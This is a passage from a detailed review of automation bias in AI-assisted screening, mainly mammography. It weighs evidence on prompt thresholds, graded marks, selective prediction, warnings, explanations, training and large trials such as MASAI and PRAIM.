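| Single-level | Mark | 1.6 | 15% |
| Single-level | No mark | 0.125 | 1.4% |
| Graded | Strong mark | 2.25 | 20% |
| Graded | Weak mark | 0.25 | 2.7% |
| Graded | No mark | 0.125 | 1.4% |

With the single-level display, even an ideal reader gives the same 15% estimate for two groups of women whose correct estimates are 20% and 2.7%. Graded marks let the designer point out more places without making them all look equally alarming.

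*Suspicious minds* (Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman, 2020) cites an experiment in which lay observers used a simulated aid to find a group of dots of a particular colour among six groups. They did slightly better when the colour of each mark showed how likely the group was to be the target than when the marks were identical. The advantage remained when the aid graded only the groups above its threshold and left the others blank. The experiment also tested two thresholds for the identical marks. One marked 80% of targets and 5% of other groups, and the other marked 95% and 20%. The choice of threshold made no significant difference to performance, but only 12 people took part in that comparison.

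Unlike real tools, the aid in this experiment made errors that were independent of the observers' errors, because the researchers gave it a signal unrelated to the colours that the observers saw. Mammography tools and readers often miss the same cancers, so the grading may add less in mammography.

Gilbert's readers used graded marks on real mammograms. When the tool correctly marked a cancerous mass, they recalled 49 of 52 women (94%) whose mark was large and 17 of 24 (71%) whose mark was small. For calcifications, recall was not significantly associated with mark size. Larger marks probably fell on more obvious masses, which would have led to more recalls anyway. But small marks may also have reassured some readers about real cancers. To find out, researchers would have to show the same cancer with a large mark to some readers and a small one to others.

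### How people misread scores

People need to know what a score for the whole case means, although it seems more precise than a mark. In the main experiment on whole-image scores in *Suspicious minds*, 43 lay observers searched synthetic images for clusters of bright specks. They could click on a suspicious spot to check whether the tool had a prompt there. In one condition, they also saw a score from 1 to 10 for how likely the image was to contain a cluster.

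A higher score did not always mean that an image was more likely to contain a cluster. Of the 34 images scored 10, 28 contained one, but the chance was one in seven both for images scored 1 and for images scored 7. The observers responded as though each step up the scale meant more risk. They spent over 10% longer on images scored above 5 than on the same images without a score, and their false alarms rose by more than a third on images scored above 7. Even on images scored 10, where extra effort was justified, they did not find significantly more clusters.

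A manufacturer can avoid this mistake by calibrating the score so that, for example, about 30% of cases scored 30% have the disease. The calibration also has to reflect how common the disease is among the clinic's patients. A score calibrated on a test set in which a third of the women have cancer would be far too high in screening, where cancer is much rarer.

Giving clinicians the tool's error rates is not a good substitute for giving them the probability of disease. *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* (2022) describes an experiment in which 28 radiologists estimated the chance of cancer in a mammogram they had not seen. They were told the prevalence of cancer, the tool's sensitivity, its false-positive rate, and whether it had called the mammogram positive or negative. For example, with a prevalence of 0.5%, a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive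 rate of 5%, a positive result means an 8.7% chance of cancer. Across all the combinations, the radiologists' estimates were an average of 30 percentage points too high. They overestimated the chance of cancer even after a negative result from a tool that never missed a cancer, when the correct answer was zero.

These radiologists trusted a negative result too little, whereas readers in the mammography experiments seem to have trusted it too much. The tasks were very different, though. The radiologists were solving a probability puzzle without an image, so they had no shadow to dismiss and may have reasoned in ways they never would at work. Their answers are better evidence that radiologists cannot easily turn error rates into probabilities than that they distrust images without prompts.

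The paper suggests that tools should display the probability of cancer directly, which would remove the arithmetic. But Agarwal's radiologists saw probabilities and became no more accurate on average.

### Withholding outputs that may be wrong

Another approach, selective prediction, hides outputs that are likely to be wrong and leaves those decisions to the clinician. Developers often estimate its benefit with simulations that assume clinicians decide as they would without AI when the tool withholds its output. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 hospital clinicians in the United States.

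The clinicians judged the same three possible causes of acute respiratory failure as in the group's earlier study of biased advice, and this time also chose treatments. Each clinician saw three cases without AI and then six with it. The model scored each disease from 0 to 100, with 50 as the dividing line between "unlikely" and "likely". (The researchers had rescaled the scores to put the line there, so a score of 60 did not mean a 60% chance of disease.)

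Three of the six AI cases included at least one prediction that the model tended to get wrong. A random group of 125 clinicians saw these predictions. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in their place, along with the predictions for the patient's other diseases. Before starting, they had to confirm that the message meant the model might or might not have predicted the disease. The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, and about one in nine of those withheld was correct. A tool in real use would have to estimate when its predictions were wrong, so it would choose less accurately.

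The table covers only the decisions for which the model's prediction was usually wrong.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated without having the disease | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Had the disease but not treated | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| False-positive diagnoses | 28% | 44% | 21% |
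| False-negative diagnoses | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Withholding the predictions removed the unnecessary treatments that wrong predictions had caused, but did not reduce missed treatments, which remained 11 points above the level without AI (p < 0.05). When a patient had the disease but the model's score was on the "unlikely" side, clinicians who saw "the model defers to you" left the patient untreated just as often as clinicians who saw the score, as if the message meant that the patient did not have the disease.

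The title's claim that selective prediction increases false negatives is true only in comparison with having no AI. Withholding wrong predictions made almost no difference to missed treatments compared with showing them. The evidence is also weaker for diagnosis, the study's primary outcome. Diagnostic false negatives rose from 39% to 46% when the tool withheld its predictions, but the rise was not statistically significant, and overall accuracy returned almost to its level without AI.

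The cases without AI always came first, so fatigue or haste could have contributed to the missed treatments. However, clinicians did not miss more treatments on the later predictions that were usually right, which is evidence against this explanation. A group working without AI throughout would have shown whether fatigue or haste played a part.

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have misunderstood the message despite the check, or that the diseases the model did score came to mind more easily. For example, a high score for heart failure could make a clinician stop looking for a second cause. Among clinicians who had never used decision support, the share of treatments missed was 13 percentage points higher when the tool withheld its predictions than without AI. Among those who had used it, the share was only 2 points higher. The researchers did not test this difference, and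 the experienced users were also older and more often physicians.

Overall, selective prediction still did at least as well as showing every prediction. On predictions that were usually right, clinicians made the correct treatment decision 76% of the time without AI, 81% with all predictions shown and 83% with selective prediction. Weighting both kinds of prediction by how many were in the study gives rough overall accuracies of 73%, 75% and 77%, in the same order. A hospital could reasonably choose selective prediction for that gain, but it should not assume that patients whose predictions are withheld are as safe as they would be without AI.

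### Telling "no finding" from "no opinion"

A mammogram with no prompts can mean that the tool found nothing, that it found something scoring just below the threshold, that it could not process the image, or that it withheld an uncertain result. Only some of these should reassure the reader, so a tool that sometimes gives no result needs to mark those cases with a visible label such as "not assessed".

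Even asking the tool about a particular spot may not help if an empty response is ambiguous. Across the two experiments in *Suspicious minds*, observers typically queried about 100 spots that had no prompt, then marked only about 3% of them as targets. Du-Crow and colleagues suggest that the observers took the lack of a prompt as reassurance, although the tool had no prompt for a tenth of the real clusters.

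In some tools, a withheld output should make the clinician more suspicious. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, tested three methods of deciding which chest X-rays a model should pass to a human. Of the X-rays used for training, 3.2% showed a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). When set to pass on about 10% of all X-rays, the methods passed on between 38% and 48% of those with a pneumothorax. If 3.2% of patients had the condition, roughly 12–16% of the X-rays passed on would show it. A clinician who assumed a withheld output meant the model had found nothing would then become less suspicious when a pneumothorax was more likely.

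The unusual mix of cases may itself confuse people. Pesenti and colleagues asked 226 lay participants to classify galaxies in images that a model had passed to them. Those who received mostly one type were less accurate on that type than those who received a balanced set. The researchers suspect that participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt correct answers when the same one kept coming up. If clinicians did the same with mostly diseased cases, they would miss disease. The result may not carry over from lay people classifying galaxies to clinicians, but it gives a reason to tell clinicians which kinds of case the tool tends to withhold prompts for.

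Withholding some outputs can also affect how people respond to the rest. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, studied lay people making personal finance decisions. An AI that sometimes gave no advice made people who considered themselves experts more likely to accept the advice it did give, and tended to make others less likely to accept it. The advice was always sound and the researchers withheld it at random, so its quality cannot explain the difference.

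A buyer can ask for a test of the "no opinion" label in which researchers show readers the same cancers without the tool, with a normal blank result, and with the label. Suppose readers find 70% of the cancers without the tool and 45% with the blank result. The label works as intended if they find about 70% with it, but a rate of about 45% means they are reading it as a negative result, whatever they say it means. By this standard, the message in Jabbour's experiment worked for unnecessary treatments but failed for missed ones.

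### When to favour fewer missing prompts

The advice from Taib's group to prioritize missing fewer cancers makes sense where missing prompts do a lot of harm and readers can reject false ones quickly and correctly. It fails when false prompts change decisions. In the example, if the 1,988 extra false marks raised the recall rate among those women by half a percentage point, threshold B would cause 10 needless recalls, or about 13 for each missed cancer it prevented. If they raised the rate by three points, it would cause 60, or about 80 for each missed cancer prevented.

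A hospital can instead start by deciding how many needless recalls it would accept to prevent one missed cancer. If it would accept 20, threshold B is worthwhile only if the extra marks raise the recall rate by less than about 0.75 percentage points. The residents in the aneurysm study recommended follow-up scans 40 percentage points more often when they saw false marks. No plausible benefit from fewer missing prompts would justify a lower threshold for readers who respond like that, unless a senior colleague checked their decisions.

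Capping the number of marks per case is another way to limit clutter. Zheng, Leader and colleagues (2004), in *Computer-aided detection schemes*, examined how a cap affected a tool's own performance on 500 cases. Unlike a threshold, a cap can leave a cancer unmarked because the woman has too many harmless spots that score higher.

A tool can also use different thresholds for different findings. Gilbert's tool was set to detect about 98% of calcifications but only 85% of masses. A low threshold for calcifications does little harm, because false marks on large benign ones are fairly easy to reject, but readers tend to find calcifications without help. They overlook masses more often, and find false marks on benign masses harder to reject. Lowering the threshold for masses would therefore offer the most help but carry the greatest risk of needless recalls, so a manufacturer should test that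 change on readers before making it.

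## Choosing the order, display, warnings and training

A hospital that cannot change a tool's threshold can still decide when readers see the prompts, what appears beside them and what readers learn about the tool beforehand. These measures often reduce one kind of error more than the other, and some make correct prompts less useful. Several of the most direct comparisons used untrained volunteers, so the effects may be much larger or smaller in clinicians.

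### Marks at once or after a first search

A tool can show its marks as soon as the image opens, or only after the reader has searched the image and given an answer. Waiting should help because the marks cannot steer the first search. For this reason, US regulators required readers using older computer-aided detection (CAD) tools to first examine the image without the marks.

Researchers at the University of Warwick compared the two orders with the method described earlier, in which volunteers look for real masses pasted onto normal mammograms. Twenty volunteers judged 1,000 images in each order, and a tenth of the images contained a cancer. The simulated tool put a red box on 60 of the 100 cancers. It put the box in the wrong place for another 20 and showed no box for the remaining 20. It also put a box on a quarter of the normal images.

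The volunteers missed 29% of the cancers when the boxes were shown from the start, and 21% when they searched first and then saw the boxes. False alarms did not differ significantly. The improvement came mainly from cancers with a box in the wrong place. For cancers with no box, the difference was not significant (p = 0.14), so the experiment does not show that searching first helps readers find unmarked cancers.

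Searching first also had a disadvantage, because volunteers missed 11% of the correctly marked cancers, compared with 6% when the boxes appeared immediately. Some had presumably decided that there was no cancer and then dismissed the box.

Which order is better therefore depends on how many cancers the tool misses. The published averages imply that searching first helped the volunteers find about 15 to 28 more of every 100 cancers that the tool missed. (The lower figure applies if the averages weight the three kinds of cancer equally, and the higher one if they weight every cancer equally.) The simulated tool missed 40% of cancers. With a tool that missed only 10%, the same effects would mean that searching first lowered overall sensitivity by about 2 to 3 points, between (0.9 × 5) − (0.1 × 28) and (0.9 × 5) − (0.1 × 15). The advantage of searching first would disappear once the tool correctly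 marked between 74% and 85% of cancers. Radiologists may be more willing than these volunteers to accept a correct mark, but a hospital with a sensitive tool should check whether they are before it delays the marks.

The volunteers who searched first also saw every image twice, so the second look may have produced some of the benefit. A fairer comparison would give both groups two looks.

The volunteers averaged 1.25 seconds for the first answer and another 0.52 seconds for the second, so the second look added about 41% to their time. If it added the same share to the 29-second unaided readings in the study by Gommers and colleagues, each woman's images would take 12 more seconds to read, or 34 more hours for every 10,000 women. A hospital could reduce this to about 14 hours by reopening only the images with marks, if the tool marked 40% of them as in the earlier example.

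Reopening only the marked images would also limit the harm from missing prompts. If the reader's answer on an unmarked image became final before the tool revealed anything, the reader could not drop a finding because the tool marked nothing. The reader might still search less carefully, expecting marks to follow, as the volunteers tested by Du-Crow and colleagues did. The Warwick researchers took the lower miss rate in their experiment as evidence against this "safety net" problem. But everyone in the experiment used the tool, so the researchers could not tell whether the first search was as thorough as an unaided one.

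### Marks on request

In a companion experiment, volunteers gave an answer and then chose whether to see the boxes. They asked to see them in only 34% of trials, and not significantly more often when a cancer was present. They missed more cancers than when the boxes appeared at once (32% compared with 26%), but had a lower false alarm rate (17% compared with 30%).

False alarms probably fell because the volunteers seldom saw the false boxes. When they asked for help on a normal image and saw a false box, they raised more false alarms than when the box had appeared immediately (p = 0.02), perhaps because they asked mainly about images they already found suspicious. The 34% figure is a poor guide to how often radiologists would ask for help. The researchers discarded about 14% of responses for taking less than a fifth of a second, which suggests that some volunteers were rushing.

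Another design lets the reader check one spot at a time. In *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support*, readers clicked on a place that worried them. If the tool had marked it, an outline appeared in a colour that showed the tool's suspicion rating, and the rest of the image stayed unmarked. Four screening radiologists and five non-radiologists experienced in reading mammograms judged 120 cases with and without this system. The 40 cancers were all masses that screening had originally missed.

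With false recalls kept below 10%, readers located 25.1% of cancers without the tool and 34.8% with it (p = 0.012). Most of the gain came from the non-radiologists, who rose from 25.2% to 39.2%. The radiologists rose from 24.9% to 29.3%, though one of the four did worse with the tool. Average reading time was almost the same, at 84.7 seconds without the tool and 85.9 with it.

On average, readers never uncovered 274 of the tool's 546 false marks, which spared them many distractions. They also failed to click on or report an average of five of its 41 correct marks (6.5 for the radiologists alone). An ordinary display would have pointed to those places. The researchers accepted this loss because they believed readers more often misjudge a mass they have seen than overlook it. Where overlooking is the main problem, the design removes the help readers need most.

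Clicking on a cancer that the tool has missed may mislead a reader more than seeing an image with no prompts, because the reader has asked about that spot and got what looks like a "no". The tool missed seven of the 40 cancers, too few to measure this effect well, so a buyer should test it separately.

### Whether a recorded first opinion protects the reader

Pesapane recommends that residents form their own reading before they open the AI's output, and says this takes fewer resources than any other protection against anchoring, the tendency to be drawn towards somebody else's answer. But clinicians can still abandon an answer they have committed to. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography experiment, participants interpreted examinations alone and then saw the AI's answer and a heatmap. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right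 and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 points among students).

The students' accuracy also fell by 3.4 points on examinations that showed disease, where patients most needed a correct reading, although it rose by 4.4 points overall. Wrong advice also reduced accuracy in the eardrum experiment by Hedman and colleagues, even though participants had answered on their own before seeing it.

People can also anchor on their own first opinion, as the Warwick volunteers did when they dismissed correct boxes. Recording that opinion may then replace some automation bias with automation neglect. These effects are not a reason to skip the first opinion, but a hospital should not count it as a safeguard merely because the software includes a step for recording it.

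Recording findings before the AI's output appears is more useful if the record limits what the tool can change. A hospital could require a second reader's agreement before anyone drops a recorded finding because the tool left it unmarked. This would enforce the old CAD instruction that readers should never cancel a recall because a mark is absent. The rule would lead to some needless recalls that the tool might have prevented, and readers could evade it by leaving doubtful findings out of the first record.

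Asking readers why they changed their opinion can help separate a useful second look from deference to the AI. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports the reasons radiology residents gave after reassessing mammograms with AI. When they changed the category, their reasons were split fairly evenly among an overlooked finding the AI had highlighted, greater trust in the AI than in their own judgement, and other or unclear reasons. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was greater trust in the AI. People may not know why they changed their minds, so these answers are clues at best. Still, a reader who becomes more confident about an image with no AI marks, without looking at it again, has no new evidence of their own.

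A stricter arrangement hides the AI's opinion from the reader. The AI and the human read independently, and an arbitration step settles disagreements. Sossavi and colleagues describe two evaluations of this approach. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, AI replaced the second radiologist, which halved the number of independent human readings and preserved cancer detection but increased arbitration by 38%. In an evaluation by Marinovich and colleagues, total human readings fell by 41%, while arbitration rose by 11% unless the researchers tuned the threshold beforehand. Hiding the AI's opinion stops the independent reader from following it, but arbitrators might still follow it if they know which opinion came from the AI. The bias could then move to a smaller number of harder cases.

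### Warnings that the tool can be wrong

A warning is easy to add, but readers may ignore it or start trusting the tool too little. The Warwick group tested warnings of two strengths on volunteers. In the first experiment, half of the 40 participants read that the boxes greatly help people find cancers. The other half read that the boxes were likely to make them miss a cancer if used incorrectly. The two groups did not differ significantly in misses or false alarms.

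The second experiment used much stronger wording. One group of 20 read that the boxes had accurately predicted where cancers were and that they should use them. The other 20 read that people rely on the boxes and fail to search properly, that the boxes are often wrong, and that they should ignore them. Half the images contained a cancer. The warned group missed fewer cancers when the box was in the wrong place (p = 0.04) and raised fewer false alarms on normal images with a box (p = 0.03). They did not miss significantly more of the cancers that were marked correctly.

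The third experiment repeated the strong warning with cancer in only 10% of the images. False alarms on falsely marked images fell again (p = 0.005), but misses did not fall significantly for any kind of cancer. Even the strong warning did not significantly change how often readers missed unmarked cancers in either experiment, perhaps because it told them to ignore boxes and these cancers had none.

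The size of the benefit is also uncertain because no group received neutral instructions. The researchers compared people told to ignore the boxes with people told to use them, so the encouragement may have increased errors as much as the warning reduced them. Telling radiologists to ignore a tool is also impractical for a hospital that has bought it. The results support telling readers plainly how the tool misleads people, but they do not show that a milder, more practical warning would work.

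Explaining the two kinds of error to participants in Skitka's flight-simulator experiment likewise reduced only commission errors. It seems easier to get people to doubt a prompt than to get them to look for something the tool missed.

### Explanations

An explanation is supposed to let the clinician check the advice. An online experiment with 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists, compared two kinds of explanation. Each physician examined eight chest X-rays and then saw simulated AI advice, which was right in six cases and wrong in two. Some physicians saw a box marking the area behind the AI's diagnosis, such as a patch of pneumonia. The others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease, with a statement that the patient's image resembled it.

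| | Box on the relevant area | Typical example of the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Accuracy when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Average time on right advice | 19.0 s | 22.7 s |
| Average time on wrong advice | 19.6 s | 23.5 s |

The box helped physicians use correct advice, but with either explanation most of them failed to reject wrong advice. The 2.5-point difference under wrong advice was not significant. If the decisions are treated as independent, the data are compatible with accuracy being anywhere from about 11 points worse to 6 points better with the box. No physicians worked without advice or with unexplained advice, so the low accuracy in the second row doesn't measure the harm done by the advice or the explanations.

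The researchers also concluded that boxes made physicians trust the AI more readily, even when it was wrong. They measured trust by dividing agreement with the AI by the time spent on its advice. A box takes less time to inspect than a second X-ray, so the score could rise without more agreement. Faster acceptance is still a concern, but the accuracy figures give no clear evidence that boxes made physicians accept more wrong diagnoses. Physicians' ratings of usefulness did not differ significantly between the two explanations, so asking them which display they preferred would not have revealed how the displays affected their accuracy.

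An explanation can expose a mistake only if the explanation looks wrong. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), which compared written and visual explanations, found that explanations improved people's performance when the explanation and the advice were both right or both wrong. Performance suffered when only one was right, for example when a correct answer came with an inaccurate explanation. A heatmap that highlights a patient's shoulder to justify a diagnosis of pneumonia could warn the clinician, but one that highlights a plausible shadow could make the mistake more convincing. Pesapane warns that heatmaps show which parts of an image influenced the model but not why. In the first experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, heatmaps did not significantly reduce the harm from a biased model. A buyer should ask to see explanations of the tool's wrong outputs, since a sales demonstration may contain only right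 ones.

*LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports that radiologists were most accurate when a language model showed its step-by-step reasoning, with similar results for general and subspecialist radiologists. This format raised diagnostic accuracy by 12.2% compared with no model, by 7.2% compared with an answer without an explanation, and by 9.7% compared with a list of possible diagnoses. These figures combine cases where the model was right with cases where it was wrong. A hospital would want the results for the wrong answers alone before choosing this format, because a wrong diagnosis may be harder to reject when it comes with a well-argued explanation.

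### Rating each piece of advice

A warning attached to a particular answer could direct the clinician's effort to where it is needed, whereas a general warning applies equally to good and bad advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this idea in 72 physicians who had training in AI. Each physician judged six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of the cases.

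One group of physicians saw only the recommendations. The other also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a benchmark, along with a numerical rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. The ratings were averages from three language models of different families. Reviewers who did not know which group each physician was in scored the second group 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

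This is some of the best evidence for any remedy, because it comes from physicians in a randomised trial. In the same group's earlier trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, errors in the advice lowered trained physicians' scores by about 14 points, so a gain of 7.6 is substantial. But the two aids were given together, so the trial cannot show which one worked. The overall score also does not show how much physicians improved on the flawed recommendations or whether they became too doubtful of the sound ones.

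The ratings might also work less well outside the trial. The researchers inserted the errors on purpose, and other models may spot these more easily than a language model's natural errors, because different models can share the same mistakes. If all three raters shared an error, the physician would see a green light beside wrong advice, which could be worse than no light. A hospital should test the ratings on the model's own errors and report how often a wrong answer gets a green light.

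Similarly, a second algorithm could flag X-rays on which it disagrees with the first, but it would help little with subtle cancers that both miss.

### Training, feedback and accountability

Training in how AI works did not protect the physicians in Qazi's earlier trial from wrong advice. Readers may need to learn how a particular tool fails and practise on its mistakes, which they rarely get the chance to do in ordinary screening. Readers also learn more from experience about false prompts than about missing ones. They can learn fairly soon that a woman they recalled because of a false mark was healthy, but they may learn that they missed an unmarked cancer only when the woman returns with an interval cancer, if ever.

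A training set can correct this imbalance. The reader judges a case with the tool's real output, then learns whether there was a cancer, where it was and whether the tool had marked it. The set should include both missed cancers and harmless shadows that the tool rightly left unmarked. If every unmarked shadow were cancer, readers would learn to ignore the absence of marks, even when it should reassure them. Trainers should also group the examples by type, because the absence of a mark is weaker evidence against a subtle cancer than against an obvious one. They should tell readers how common each error is in the clinic, since errors will be more common in the training set.

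Some indirect evidence suggests that familiarity with decision support tools helps. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment on withholding predictions, the predictions that were usually wrong reduced accuracy by 12 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 9 among those who had. Withholding these predictions restored 3 of the 12 points for the first group and all 9 for the second. Familiar users may have better understood that a withheld prediction was not a negative result, but the two groups also differed in age and profession.

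Inexperienced clinicians are an obvious group to train first. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* argues that junior doctors gain most from correct alerts and lose most from wrong ones, and so should use AI only with training and oversight. In the same study, emergency medicine specialists gained 42.6 points on subtle cases, so senior doctors should be trained too. They may need different lessons, since Rosbach and colleagues warn that experienced pathology staff, who relied on the AI less, may underuse accurate advice.

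*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then used a chatbot in a specially designed diagnostic exercise. Pesapane's proposed syllabus for radiology residents includes telling a score from a probability, noticing when they are reading faster, and writing a line whenever they reject the model's output or let it override their own reading. The syllabus is one radiologist's opinion, but it addresses several of the problems described in earlier sections.

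To test such training, researchers could randomise readers to practise with the tool's known errors or spend the same time on ordinary cases. Several weeks later, both groups would read new cases with and without the tool. Suppose missing prompts lower sensitivity by 20 percentage points in the control group and 10 in the trained group, while correct marks raise it by 5 in both. The training would then have halved the harm and kept the benefit. If correct marks no longer helped the trained group, the training would only have taught them to ignore the tool.

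Holding readers accountable for their decisions could encourage them to check more carefully, but if the software requires a reason only when they overrule the AI, agreeing becomes easier than disagreeing. In Bernstein's chest X-ray experiment, keeping the AI's result on file slightly increased unnecessary scans. It would be fairer to require a short reason whenever the final decision differs from the reader's recorded first opinion, in either direction. The reasons could later show whether readers had found new evidence or deferred to the tool.

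### Matching the remedy to the error

| Remedy | Omission errors | Commission errors | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search first, then see all marks | Fewer when the mark was in the wrong place; no clear effect when there was no mark | No clear effect | Weak: 20 volunteers, who also got a second look |
| Marks on request | No reduction shown | Fewer, mainly because readers see fewer false marks | Weak: 19 volunteers; a nine-reader study supports better interpretation of masses |
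| Rule that a first finding stands even if unmarked | Should reduce them | No effect expected | Reasoning only |
| AI as an independent reader | Should prevent them before arbitration | Should prevent them before arbitration | Good for workload and cancer detection; indirect for automation bias |
| Mild warning | No clear effect | No clear effect | Weak: 40 volunteers |
| Strong warning | Fewer only when cancers were common and the mark was in the wrong place | Fewer | Weak to moderate: two experiments with volunteers, no neutral group |
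| Box showing the area behind the advice | No reduction shown | No reduction shown | Moderate for better use of correct advice: 220 physicians; weak for wrong advice |
| Benchmark accuracy plus a rating for each answer | Not separated | Not separated | Moderate for the overall score: randomised trial of 72 physicians |
| Withholding outputs likely to be wrong | No reduction | Fewer | Moderate: randomised experiment by Jabbour and colleagues with 259 clinicians |
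| Explaining the two kinds of error | No reduction | Fewer | Weak for medicine: students in a flight simulator |
| Practice on the tool's known errors, with feedback | Could reduce them | Could reduce them | Indirect: comparisons of familiar and unfamiliar users |
| Giving a reason for every changed opinion | Could reduce them | Could reduce them | Reasoning only |

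## Checking the effect in routine care

A reader study can show that missing prompts make readers overlook cancers, but it can't show how many women in a screening programme are harmed as a result. A live trial comes closer because it follows real patients. Cancers are as rare as in routine screening, readers have earlier mammograms and a colleague's second opinion, and their decisions affect a real person's health. The trial measures the tool's net effect, which combines the gain from cancers it marks with the loss from cancers it misses.

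A live trial rarely isolates the harm from missing prompts. If a reader dismisses a cancer because the AI tool didn't mark it, the cancer stays hidden until it causes symptoms or the next screen finds it. To measure this harm, researchers have to follow the women screened long enough to find these cancers. They also have to run the tool on the control group's mammograms without showing anyone the output, so that they can compare the cancers it missed in both groups.

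Even then, the numbers are small. Suppose a trial puts 53,000 women in each group, six in 1,000 have cancer, and the tool misses 10% of the cancers, or about 32 in each group. If missing prompts lower readers' sensitivity on these from 70% to 45%, readers with the tool will find 14 instead of 22. A difference of eight would be too small to detect among the 318 cancers in each group. Comparing only those 32 in each group would reveal it, but with a 95% confidence interval of about 23 percentage points either way.

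### What happened when older tools spread

CAD became standard in the United States before anyone had established its net effect. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first device for mammography in 1998, and Medicare began paying extra for CAD in 2002. By 2008, radiologists were using CAD on 74% of mammograms, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*.

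Joshua Fenton and colleagues (2007) studied 429,345 mammograms from 43 American centres, seven of which adopted computer-aided detection during the study. NEJM Clinician reports that specificity at those seven fell from 90.2% to 87.2% after adoption, or about 300 more false alarms per 10,000 healthy women. Biopsies rose by 19.7%. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

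According to AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*, critics objected that radiologists had used CAD for only 7% of the mammograms and that different radiologists had read with and without it. The centres may also still have been learning to use the tool.

A later study, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015), was much harder to dismiss on those grounds. It compared digital mammograms that radiologists had read with and without CAD. It covered more than 625,000 mammograms, 271 radiologists and 66 facilities, according to Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute's *Computer-aided detection does not improve breast cancer screening* (2015). Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, specificity was almost identical, and radiologists found 4.1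 cancers per 1,000 women either way.

Lehman's group also looked separately at radiologists who had read mammograms both with and without CAD. For these radiologists, the odds of detecting a cancer were about half as high with CAD (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). Missing marks could explain this, but so could differences between the women at facilities with and without CAD. Neither Fenton nor Lehman divided the cancers by whether the tool had marked them, so their results cannot show whether CAD improved the detection of some cancers and worsened the detection of others.

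### The MASAI trial

Better evidence supports current tools. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious findings. Two radiologists read the mammograms with the highest scores, and one radiologist read the rest.

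ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* gives the counts behind the main results.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers within two years | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
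| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The 12% reduction in interval cancers described in news reports is a difference of 11 cancers, which could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers aimed to show that the rate was no more than 20% higher with AI, and the upper bound of 18% was just within that limit.

The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but most of it comes from finding more cancers at screening rather than from having fewer interval cancers. Sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening found, so it rises when screening finds more, even if just as many women develop a cancer before the next screen. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78%. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, or the next screen might have caught them in time.

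MASAI makes a large overall increase in missed cancers unlikely, but it doesn't rule out that the AI made radiologists more likely to miss the cancers it missed. For example, the AI's marks could have prevented 21 interval cancers while missing marks caused 10, and the trial would have recorded the same net reduction of 11. Cancers on low-scoring scans also had one reader instead of two, as well as no AI mark, so even a proven excess of interval cancers among low-scoring women would not show that automation bias was the cause.

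Kristina Lång, who leads the trial, told AuntMinnie that her team is running the same AI on the control group's mammograms (Allegretto, *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*). Despite that title, the AI group had fewer interval cancers. Lång wants to test whether AI reduces false positives among low-scoring mammograms and missed cancers among high-scoring ones. The same data would let her team test whether AI increases missed cancers among low-scoring mammograms, the comparison that matters most for automation bias. The team is also reviewing the interval cancers to see which were visible in retrospect.

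Hospitals are adopting AI before these questions have been answered. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have begun to introduce AI-supported screening, which cut radiologists' reading workload by 44% in the trial.

### Examinations that the AI tagged normal

The German PRAIM study already has the AI's output for both its AI group and its comparison group. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women screened at 12 sites, where two radiologists read each mammogram. The AI analysed every mammogram, but only radiologists who chose to use its viewing software saw the results. A woman was in the AI group if at least one of her two readers had used that software.

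The software tagged about 57% of mammograms "normal" in the worklist before the radiologist opened them. It also had a "safety net" for the 1.5% it rated most suspicious. If a radiologist read one of these as unsuspicious, an alert showed the location of the finding, and the radiologist could accept or reject it. The software showed nothing for the remaining mammograms.

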